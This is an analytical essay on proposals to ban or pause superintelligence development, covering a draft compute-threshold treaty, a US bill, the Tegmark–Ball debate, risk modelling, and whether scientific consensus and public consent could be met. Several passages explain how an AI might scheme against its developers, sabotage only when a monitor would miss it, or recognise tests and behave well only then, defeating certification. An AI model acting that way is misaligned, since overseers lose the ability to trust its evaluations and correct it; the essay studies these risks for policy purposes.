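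With a trigger, companies give up nothing until there is evidence of danger, and safety researchers can study more capable models in the meantime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the reasons against waiting. The institute believes that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. The paper argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and by the time a test finds one, the model exists. Governments would then have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones. Waiting would also give AI chips time to spread and rival states time to build secret facilities. A very cautious trigger could avoid most of this, but it would probably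 start the halt almost at once.

The institute has therefore drafted a treaty that would set limits from the start, according to how many operations a training run uses.

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors and could use only approved techniques.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.
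- For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the legal limit would be 10²³.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would take about two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft would require owners to keep any larger cluster in a monitored facility, so that nobody could secretly do an illegal run much faster than that.

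These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had built between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ line. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale. The draft also restricts research on better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year, so a fixed limit would otherwise permit increasingly capable models.

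They also list what might have to be true before governments lifted the restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they take on;
- there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls prevent misuse and stop the technology from spreading;
- a globally monitored project exists that would develop AI with due caution.

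Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. But the list of conditions is in the discussion that accompanies the treaty, not in the draft articles on duration and revision. Those articles give the agreement "unlimited duration" and allow its council, at first just the United States and China, to amend it only by consensus. Apart from a phrase in the preamble about "present conditions", the text that states would sign looks more like a categorical prohibition than a conditional moratorium.

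By default, nothing changes under the draft without consensus, so the limits are hard to loosen but can also be hard to tighten. The head of the treaty's technical body may lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If a discovery made training runs of 10²³ operations dangerous and one of the two governments did not believe they were, the limit would go back up to 10²⁴ after thirty days.

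Stop AI, a civil resistance group, wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, not just until it is proven safe, to prevent human extinction, mass job loss and other harms. Proof of safety might address the fear of extinction, but a perfectly obedient AI could still put everyone out of work. A permanent ban is therefore easier to defend as a way of protecting jobs than as a way of preventing extinction.

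In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. As they summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and halt other advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The condition for ending the wider pause is much easier to meet than PauseAI's, because a government could set up the regulator and publish the rules before anyone had learned how to make AI safer.

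| Proposal | What starts the halt | What it covers | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty or national laws | General models above GPT-4's level | Knowing how to build them safely, under democratic control |
| Alaga and Schuett | A model's failure in a safety test | That model and similar ones | Reaching a safety threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | A treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and related research | Amendment by consensus |
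| Sanders and Casar | An American law | Superintelligence, and other advanced AI | For superintelligence, nothing named; for the rest, a working regulator |
| Stop AI | Government bans | Smarter-than-human AI | Nothing named |

### Which systems the ban would cover

A ban that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late. The law has to cover projects that are on the way to building it, and it may be hard to tell these from projects that will only ever produce a useful tool.

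In 2025 the podcaster Liron Shapira hosted a debate about this, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued that a ban needs a statute that defines what is banned, and that any definition would cover systems people want. He imagined an AI that had solved all the open problems in mathematics, compressed decades of scientific progress into a few years, and was better than anyone at law and programming. He expected something like it by about 2030 and did not think it would be especially dangerous.

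AI has already come a good part of the way in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The month before, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Many problems remain unsolved, so nobody has built the system Ball described. But if Congress had defined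 superintelligence in 2025 as the ability to settle famous conjectures, the law would now ban models from at least two companies, regardless of how dangerous they were.

The example is less helpful to Ball in another respect, because his imagined system also speeds up AI research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop development before any system can do that on its own. So people who agreed on what the system could do might still disagree about whether the ban should cover it.

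Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied that the law does not need to define superintelligence. It could list the harms society will not accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the government, and make companies show independent experts that their systems would not cause them. His model was the regulation of medicines. After thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, banning only drugs that cause missing limbs would have been foolish, because the next drug might damage the kidneys. Regulators instead make companies measure all of a drug's side effects.

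Ball answered that aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for positive facts about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He said nobody knows what the equivalent facts would be for an AI that can do almost anything. He also expected the list of harms to grow. Once a regulator existed, industries under threat would press it to count job losses as a harm, and they could use the regulator to block changes that were good for everyone else.

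Tegmark's proposal avoids the need to define superintelligence by replacing the ban with a licensing regime, as Ball pointed out. This regime would cover many systems that the Statement does not. Somebody would also have to decide which systems needed a licence. Tegmark suggests those that "plausible experts think could cause harm", which is no clearer than a definition of superintelligence. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, but an AI might escape control while its developers were still testing it. Regulators would therefore have to decide before training began, when there is no model to examine, just as they approve nuclear reactors before construction.

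Scher and colleagues chose to count operations because nobody can confidently predict before training what a system will be able to do, which is what they would rather limit. Their draft defines superintelligence by harm, as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to apply that definition, because the draft treats any unauthorised training run that breaks the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The rule is workable because inspectors can count operations, but it would catch many harmless models, as Ball feared. The institute accepts this drawback and would reduce it with exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

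The Sanders and Casar bill uses both kinds of definition. One, which is close to Tegmark's list, covers systems able to disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. The other covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. That threshold is much lower than outperforming all humans at essentially everything. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people in most fields. A permanent ban on superintelligence might therefore apply to a product already on sale.

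### When safety takes longer than the lead allows

The time needed to meet a lifting condition depends on how fast safety research reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that speed. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled a regulator who must make two promises without knowing that speed. One is a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. The other is a deadline, under which no advance may arrive more than twelve months later than it would have at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The ceiling works rather like a lifting condition, since developers may go further only when the risk is low enough.

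Gan took most of the starting numbers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The clock starts when AI can do all software engineering and stops when AI outperforms top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The danger at any moment is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of moving to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

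where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S rises by 0.69, the hazard halves.

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about a 4.8 per cent chance of catastrophe each month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge, S, therefore has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05, which would halve the hazard nearly six times. If a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, S would grow by about 0.236 a month and take at least 17.2 months to reach that level. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the rival allows. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could both keep the hazard below the ceiling and meet the 30-month deadline.

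Both promises can hold under a rather drastic plan. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, but customers get no service for two and a half years.

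A more ordinary pause fails. In this version, the laboratory moves only its development budget into safety work, then returns to spending its usual 5 per cent on safety when the pause ends. At full speed the hazard would end at 1.20 a month, about 24 times the ceiling, so the pause has to add about 3.2 to S. At about 0.186 a month, that would take 17.2 months (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), but the lead allows only 12.

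The gap widens when Gan changes two assumptions. Safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learn from the weakest model does not apply to the strongest. A laboratory that paused immediately would lose half the value of its work and miss the later rise in productivity. It would need 35.5 months of learning, and its rival would catch up nearly two years before it finished.

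The model can also help judge whether a pause should wait for a trigger. Under the original assumptions, a year's pause works best if it starts immediately. Under the changed ones, it works best if it starts a little over nine months in, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 27 per cent. An immediate pause cuts it to 30 per cent, so waiting gains little, and no starting date keeps the hazard below the original ceiling. If the regulator triples the ceiling, a pause has to begin between months 13.5 and 15.8, so a trigger would have to go off within a window of about ten weeks. Before then, researchers learn too little that lasts, and afterwards the hazard has already passed the ceiling.

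These results depend on the generous assumptions that laboratories obey the rules, outside assessors can measure the hazard, and the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts. Gan also assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the regulator does, and represents the rival as a fixed number of months that does not change in response to anything. The 75 per cent figure is also a judgement, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan's limits on productivity stay the same at those lower figures, but only because the model lowers the ceiling in proportion. A regulator who kept the original ceiling would find it much easier to meet.

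The conflict in Gan's model arises because the rival does not stop. If the halt also bound the rival, researchers could take 35.5 months, or several decades. This is the main reason for making a conditional halt global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. PauseAI wants a global treaty too, but it also urges individual countries to pause now, which is hard to reconcile with a halt of indeterminate length. Even under a treaty, governments might fear a secret project more than they feared building superintelligence themselves. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders could then abandon the agreement before its conditions were met.

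### Russell's description of the Statement

Stuart Russell presented the Statement as a safety requirement rather than a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense". He is right that it differs from the usual moratorium if that means one that ends on a set date, as the 2023 letter's pause would have done. He is also right that it shares a default rule with safety regulation: the developer may not go ahead when the evidence is in doubt.

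One company can normally meet a safety requirement by itself. A drug company runs its own trials, and if they go well it can expect permission to sell the drug, even if its competitors' drugs have failed. Tegmark's licensing scheme would work like that, and Russell's description suits it well. The Statement's conditions, however, apply to the whole field. A laboratory that solved the control problem by itself would still have to wait for other scientists to agree and for the public to accept superintelligence. Even then, governments would not have to let it start, because the two conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

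## Scientific consensus on safety as a condition

The Statement's first condition for lifting the prohibition is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The words "will be done" make this condition harder to meet than it may look. A researcher who thought somebody had found a reliable way to control superintelligence, but expected a rushed company to skip steps, should say that the condition is not met. Scientists would therefore need to know who was going to build the system and under what supervision, as well as whether anyone could build it safely.

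The Statement does not specify what evidence should convince scientists. It might be a mathematical proof, a low failure rate in tests, or a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each of its claims. Scientists might also come to agree without settling on any of these.

### Kinds of evidence

A proof would be the strongest evidence of safety, and PauseAI asks for one in one version of its demand. Engineers have proved that some small but critical programs, such as the core of an operating system, meet their specifications. A proof about a superintelligent system would be far longer, but AI can now help write long proofs that a computer checks.

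It is harder to decide what theorem to prove. "People stay in control" is not a mathematical statement, so someone would have to define control and describe the world in which the AI acts, including the people it deals with. The proof would hold only for the world described. If the description left out the possibility that the AI could talk a guard into opening a door, even a flawless proof would not rule that out.

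Testers can measure a system's failure rate without knowing why it behaves as it does, by running it many times and counting what goes wrong. Most people come to trust a lift or a kettle this way, and the method works well when failures are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive.

A safety case can combine proofs, tests and ordinary reasoning. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, applied one to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. They considered the danger that the agent might scheme, meaning secretly work against the company. The case included a claim that the company could take the agent down if it misbehaved. That claim raised three questions about timing: how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent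 might become more capable in the meantime, and what would happen to code already in shipped products. A developer who has to write down the reasoning behind such claims may find gaps that a high test score would not reveal.

Until recently, a good safety case also showed that the people who wrote it understood their system. Barrett and colleagues warn that this may no longer be true, because developers work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent case that no human understands. They therefore propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the case, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it. They have designed these tests but not yet given them to anyone.

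Experts could agree that a system is safe when it is dangerous, or fail to agree when it is safe. The Statement's drafters still had a decent reason to choose consensus as the condition, because nobody knew in 2025 which kind of evidence would become available, and a consensus can rest on whatever researchers eventually find. However, a developer who wants to meet the condition can't look up what evidence to produce.

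### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

In Shapira's debate with Dean Ball, Max Tegmark argued that other industries already have to satisfy independent experts before they sell anything dangerous. His main example was thalidomide, which he said had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. That figure is far too high. Worldwide estimates are usually around 10,000, and few of those babies were American, because the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve the drug for sale in those years.

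The actual history supports Tegmark's argument better than his own version does. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had not foreseen the birth defects. She delayed the application because she found the manufacturer's evidence of safety insufficient, and later because of reports of nerve damage in adults. She still had not approved it in late 1961, when doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. Because the manufacturer had to prove the drug was safe, the rule protected people from a harm that nobody at the agency was looking for.

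It could do so only because other countries had sold the drug first, and birth defects there had revealed the harm. If a superintelligent system escaped control everywhere at once, no unaffected country would remain to learn from the others. The American trials also caused harm. The company had given samples to doctors, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. Testing AI may also be dangerous.

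Ball said the Food and Drug Administration needed deep reform, but he did not want it abolished. Its trials measure average effects across large groups of patients, whereas many new treatments have to suit one person's disease. An economy of clinical trials has grown up around the old approach. He expected rules for AI to entrench mistaken assumptions in the same way.

Tegmark also cited nuclear reactors, saying that the law requires a company to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. In the United States, regulators use this figure as a benchmark, but it is not written into a statute. Such accidents are too rare to measure directly, so engineers break an accident down into steps and multiply their likelihoods. If a plant loses its outside power once in ten years, and its backup generators fail one time in 1,000 when needed, it will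 lose both about once in 10,000 years.

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake that cut off outside power also caused the tsunami that flooded the generators. With AI the problem could be worse. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task out of 100, and a monitoring system misses one attempt out of 100. If these failures were independent, sabotage would succeed in one task out of 10,000. But a capable model might act only when it expected the monitor to miss it, and then nearly every attempt would succeed.

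The threshold might also be too lax. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, so a rate of one meltdown per reactor in 10,000 years allows about one meltdown worldwide every 25 years. Societies have tolerated roughly that rate because a meltdown ruins only the surrounding district. If the accident were human extinction, a risk of one in 10,000 a year would add up to about 1 per cent over a century.

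Ball preferred to compare AI with aviation, where regulators certify a plane's parts without asking for proof that it will never crash. They also examine the firms that make the parts, including how information moves through the business and who is responsible for risk. Tegmark accepted all this but said that the government wants to know how the whole plane performs, such as how many hours it flies on average before a failure, and that the company may choose how to achieve that performance.

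Ball and Tegmark are both partly right about aviation. American and European rules do set a figure for an aircraft's systems: a failure that would bring the plane down should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That is 114,000 years, too long to test directly, so manufacturers have to show it by reasoning from the parts, much as reactor engineers do. Barrett and colleagues describe the step from everyday reliability to aviation's as a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". It is possible because engineers know what a turbine blade is for and how it cracks. Nobody can yet take a frontier model apart and explain what its pieces are for and how they fail. Ball offered the aviation comparison as an argument against Tegmark's regulator, but it also shows how far AI is from meeting aviation's safety standard.

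Ball preferred standards to grow out of experience, as people build a technology, use it, sue when it hurts them, and slowly write down what they have learned. Tegmark agreed that this had worked for cars and fire, but thought it stopped working for technologies so powerful that one mistake was too many, such as hydrogen bombs and superintelligence.

### Thirty thousand clean trials

A failure rate sounds like the most practical standard, and the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a system fails in a proportion *p* of tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising, and they usually call it surprising if it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

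*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 tasks. To lower that upper bound to one in 10,000, they need 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 in all if the system fails once.

A company could run 30,000 trials. If each were a month-long project, they would take 2,500 years of work, but thousands of copies of a model can work at the same time. Even if every trial were clean, a system that did a million such tasks a day could still be failing up to 100 times a day. To reach the aviation figure of one in a billion, testers would need three billion clean trials.

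The trials also have to be independent of one another and resemble real use. Testers may learn little more from thirty thousand variations on one scenario than from a few hundred different scenarios. A more serious problem is that a model, unlike a pill, may behave differently during testing. In 2026, several system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, described models that showed signs of recognising evaluations.

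A model might misbehave in one task out of 100 when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99.9 per cent of tests, it will mistake about 30 of 30,000 trials for real use, and it has a 74 per cent chance of completing all 30,000 without misbehaving. If it does, the testers would certify a failure rate below one in 10,000, when the true rate in use was 100 times higher. More trials of the same kind would eventually expose this model, but they would never expose one that recognised every test.

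The method also assumes that testers can survive a failure and count it. They can if the failure is a bad medical answer, but the first permanent escape by an AI would end the testing, so anyone still able to check the record would find no such failure. Ball told Tegmark that he had seen no persuasive account of how, mechanically, AI would cause extinction. Tegmark answered that nobody could have observed an extinction, since "by definition, we wouldn't be talking here today." He is right that the lack of a past catastrophe is weak evidence of safety. But Ball was asking for a mechanism, and researchers can look for one without a catastrophe by testing separately whether models can copy themselves, deceive their supervisors or get hold of money and computers.

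### The circularity objection

In his opening statement, Ball argued that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe through speculation alone. They have to build it, or at least large parts of it, and study it under constraint. A ban "until proven safe" forbids this work, so it prevents researchers from gathering the evidence needed to lift it. Heyns's moratorium on killer robots had a milder form of the same problem, because a robot can be tested on a firing range with little risk that it will escape human control.

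One reply is that researchers can learn from weaker models, which the Statement would not prohibit. They can plant a hidden goal in a small model and see whether their methods find it, or check whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. But this reply depends on the results carrying over to a system that nobody has tested, and some will not. In Gan's less favourable scenario, half of what researchers learn from the weakest model is useless for the strongest.

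Physicists once closed a similar gap. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. As the pile grew, they measured how strongly it multiplied neutrons and could predict at which layer the reaction would sustain itself. They could do this because they had a quantity that changed smoothly as the pile grew and a theory of what would happen when it reached a known value. AI researchers have curves that predict some kinds of performance, but no comparable measure of how near a model is to escaping control.

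Theory is the second way to avoid the circularity. If researchers understood why a training method gives a model the goals its developers intended, they might be able to show, without building anything dangerous, that the method would still work on a much more intelligent model. But a theorem about idealised agents may not describe the model that a company actually trains, and somebody eventually has to train that model to find out.

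The remaining reply is to let a few approved projects do the dangerous work under supervision. PauseAI would license particular training runs, and Scher and colleagues anticipate a single monitored project in their draft treaty. Tegmark compared such arrangements with biosafety rules, under which scientists may study the deadliest germs only in special laboratories and with prior approval. This reply breaks the circle most directly, but it also gives up the most, because the ban then applies only to everyone else. The approved project runs the risk that the ban was meant to prevent, before there is a consensus that it can do so safely.

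Ball also disliked this outcome because it would give a sanctioned group a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". He feared a tyranny in which a small ruling group holds the tools of force, a protected middle class lives off its legal privileges, and a large underclass has little power over its own life. He thought licensing would make that more likely. Campaigners who answer the circularity objection with a sanctioned project therefore need to say who would restrain it, which is a political question that safety research won't settle.

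The objection succeeds against a demand that the finished system be tested before anyone may build it. It is weaker against a consensus formed in stages, in which researchers predict how the next, slightly stronger model will behave, build it if they agree, and stop if the predictions fail. That would be closer to Alaga and Schuett's thresholds than to a flat prohibition. And if nobody can know whether superintelligence is safe without building it, a developer who is free to build it will not know beforehand either.

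### Whether the condition could ever be met

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, argued that a pause of this kind would probably last much longer than its supporters intended. They worry most about an AI that hides its intentions even from people who examine it closely, and Barnett saw no method that could prove such an AI safe in a strict sense. Without a great advance in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, he doubted that companies could meet that standard in decades, "or perhaps even centuries", let alone in six months.

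He also thought the pause would tend to prolong itself. Chips keep improving and accumulating while training is on hold, so the first run after the pause could produce a sudden jump in ability. A longer pause would make the jump bigger and give people more reason to delay training again. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date.

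Barnett was objecting to a demand for proof, but a consensus could rest on weaker evidence, just as people agree that bridges are safe without a theorem about each one. His argument still has some force, because an AI that hides its intentions would also make test results and safety cases unreliable. How much force it has depends on interpretability and on whether AI can speed up safety research as it has sped up mathematics. His estimate of decades predates that progress in mathematics and may turn out to be too long.

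Another dispute is over how much a delay of decades matters. Barnett points to the cures and wealth people would go without. Tegmark told Ball that if safe superintelligence took 20 years instead of three, people would be better off using controllable tools in the meantime, including AI that helps to discover drugs and drive cars. His answer is persuasive if such tools can deliver most of the benefits, but less so for someone whose disease only a much more capable system could cure in time.

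Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, goes further than Barnett. He argues that nobody can ever fully control a superintelligence, so more research will not help. In one example, a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. If it brakes at once in the middle of a motorway, the passenger is in control but may be killed. If it waits for a safe place, or guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one, the ride is safer but the car makes more of the decisions. Yampolskiy thinks every arrangement gives up either some control or some safety.

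If he is right, the Statement's condition can't be honestly met, and the conditional moratorium is a categorical prohibition in practice. That would suit signatories like Stephen Fry, who sees no need for superintelligence, but not Yoshua Bengio, who wants to advance towards it safely. Unlike a permanent ban, the moratorium also depends on what scientists believe, so if they agreed on a method that did not work, governments could lift it by mistake.

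Yampolskiy's argument is more convincing about full control than about enough control. A passenger in a taxi has handed over nearly all the decisions but can still ask to get out. The car example doesn't show whether people could keep that last power over something much cleverer than they are. Yampolskiy also draws on computer science results showing that no general method can decide how every possible program will behave. But developers only need to understand one system, which they can design to be easy to understand, though today's frontier models are very hard to understand.

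Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has a different reason to doubt that scientists will agree in time. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent, a rough number that reflects how many basic disagreements about AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and sees this as a reason to pause now. It also makes the default rule important, because if scientists stay divided, a ban that lasts until they agree AI is safe will continue, while a policy that requires them to agree on the danger first will never start.

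### How far experts agree now

In Shapira's debate, Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people below 1 per cent, perhaps at 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90 per cent if companies could go on releasing systems without binding safety standards. Ball has since sounded more worried. By September 2026 he was working at OpenAI, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted an essay in which he called a real loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". He was describing AI agents that earn money, rent computers and spread beyond anyone's reach. That is well short of extinction, so he may still hold his earlier estimate.

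Surveys of researchers show less extreme disagreement. The best-known is a 2023 survey of 2,778 people. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to the survey's plainest question, about the chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Five per cent is low enough for newspapers to report that most researchers expect things to go well. It is also five times the risk over a century from a reactor at the regulators' benchmark, so the typical answer does not amount to a judgement that AI is safe.

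Researchers at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI experts in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54 per cent thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33 per cent thought the two were about equal and 9 per cent saw more risks. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent named long-term existential risk as their greatest worry. These results need not contradict the 2023 survey, which asked different questions. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already a problem.

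Critics have long complained that the wording of survey questions determines the answers. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers suspect the funders of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, of influencing its framing. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey ought to ask about existential risk. A government that wanted to know whether a consensus existed would face the same dispute over its own questionnaire, with far more at stake.

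Opinion seems to have moved since those surveys. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote of "a real risk" that progress would outrun their ability to understand or control the systems. They chose to sign, so they don't represent all their colleagues, and they asked for the means to slow down rather than a halt. The safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

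Growing agreement that AI is dangerous does not bring the Statement's condition closer to being met, and if anything makes the ban easier to start and harder to end. None of these surveys included a question on whether superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", but most researchers would be very unlikely to say yes at present.

AI researchers also disagree along institutional lines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study based on 25 long interviews, found that people at frontier companies regularly discuss AI that improves itself, while academics were systematically sceptical of it. Both groups still treated automated AI research as an important risk because it would speed up all the others. They doubted the value of red lines (fixed limits that AI must not cross) and preferred rules that make companies disclose more. A consensus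 among academics might therefore differ from one among company researchers, and neither group seems keen on the sort of fixed threshold that would make it easy to check whether the condition for lifting a halt had been met.

Few studies include many experts from outside the West. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in several rounds, and of those who gave a region, 79 per cent were in North America or Europe and 8 per cent in Asia. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which methods would deal with them. The paper predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority for now, but expects views to converge as the risks become more obvious. That is plausible for views about danger, but agreement on a remedy also depends on someone finding one.

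Safety researchers can find it hard to agree even on a much smaller question, as one experiment shows. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, wanted to know whether AI models could pick the better of two proposals for safety research, so they first needed to know which proposals human experts preferred. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their differences in pairs and scored the proposals again.

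Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's 53 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Afterwards, agreement across all judgements was 49 per cent, so discussion had not increased it. Agreement was 68 per cent among judgements made with strong confidence, but these were only 65 of the 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores were at least two points apart, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated 77 per cent agreement on the remaining 92 pairs. A stricter method gave 83 per cent, but they could apply it to only 50 of those pairs.

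The researchers were judging which ideas looked promising, and people may well agree more about finished results than about plans. They had little time for each proposal, and some of their disagreements came from misreading the text. Others were about whether a technique would work at all, and a consensus on superintelligence would have to overcome that kind of disagreement. The 77 per cent figure is also for pairs that the experimenters selected because the choice seemed clear. A government could find a consensus in much the same way by asking only confident experts about only the clearest cases.

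AI models did worse than the humans. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues think future models could do as well as the humans, and Fable 5 already reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Such models might do much of the research that Barnett expected to take decades. But scientists could not count a model's assessment towards a consensus on whether AI is safe unless they already had reason to trust the model.

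## Public buy-in as a condition

A scientific consensus on safety would not by itself meet the Statement's second condition, "strong public buy-in". People might accept the safety case and still not want a machine to do their work, or not want the company or country that owns it to have so much power.

Scientists can be mistaken about whether the first condition, safety, has been met, because it is a question of fact. Public buy-in is a choice, so a public that turned down a safe superintelligence might be foolish, but it would not be mistaken about whether it had agreed.

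### The argument from consent

The case for the second condition applies the principle of medical consent to technology. A surgeon who is certain that an operation will succeed still needs the patient's permission, and the patient may refuse for bad reasons or for none. Similarly, superintelligence would change how everybody lives, probably permanently, and nobody could avoid it by declining to buy it, so its builders ought to ask everyone else first. Aguirre makes this kind of argument in complaining that no developer had asked humanity. Bengio, whom Hardin also quotes, wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future".

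Danger strengthens the argument. A climber may accept a one-in-twenty chance of dying on a mountain but may not force a stranger to take the same risk. But the argument would hold without danger, as it does for the surgeon.

One objection to requiring public buy-in is that societies have rarely asked for it before adopting a technology. Nobody voted on electricity or the smartphone, and it is now hard to opt out of the internet. Supporters can answer that these technologies spread slowly enough for governments to correct mistakes, which may not be possible with superintelligence. This is a large difference, though only one of degree.

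I find a different problem harder to answer on the supporters' behalf.

A patient decides about one body, but a public decides by majority, so some people get what they refused whichever way the vote goes. If 60 per cent accept superintelligence, the other 40 per cent have not consented to it. A majority vote to refuse it would likewise be imposed, without their consent, on people dying of diseases it might have cured. Public buy-in is therefore more like an election result, which the losers accept if the procedure was fair, than a patient's consent.

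Treating refusal as the default also needs a reason. The best one is that a public that waits can change its mind later, while going ahead may be irreversible.

### Whose acceptance, and how to measure it

The Statement does not specify which public has to accept superintelligence. If only Americans and Chinese count, because their companies are closest to building it, about a fifth of humanity decides for the rest. If everyone counts equally, people in India and China have more than a third of the votes, and polls have generally found the Chinese more favourable to AI than Americans. If each country must agree separately, even the smallest can hold up the others. The consent argument is a reason to count the whole world, since it is based on the consent of the people who would live with the consequences, but no existing institution could hold such a vote.

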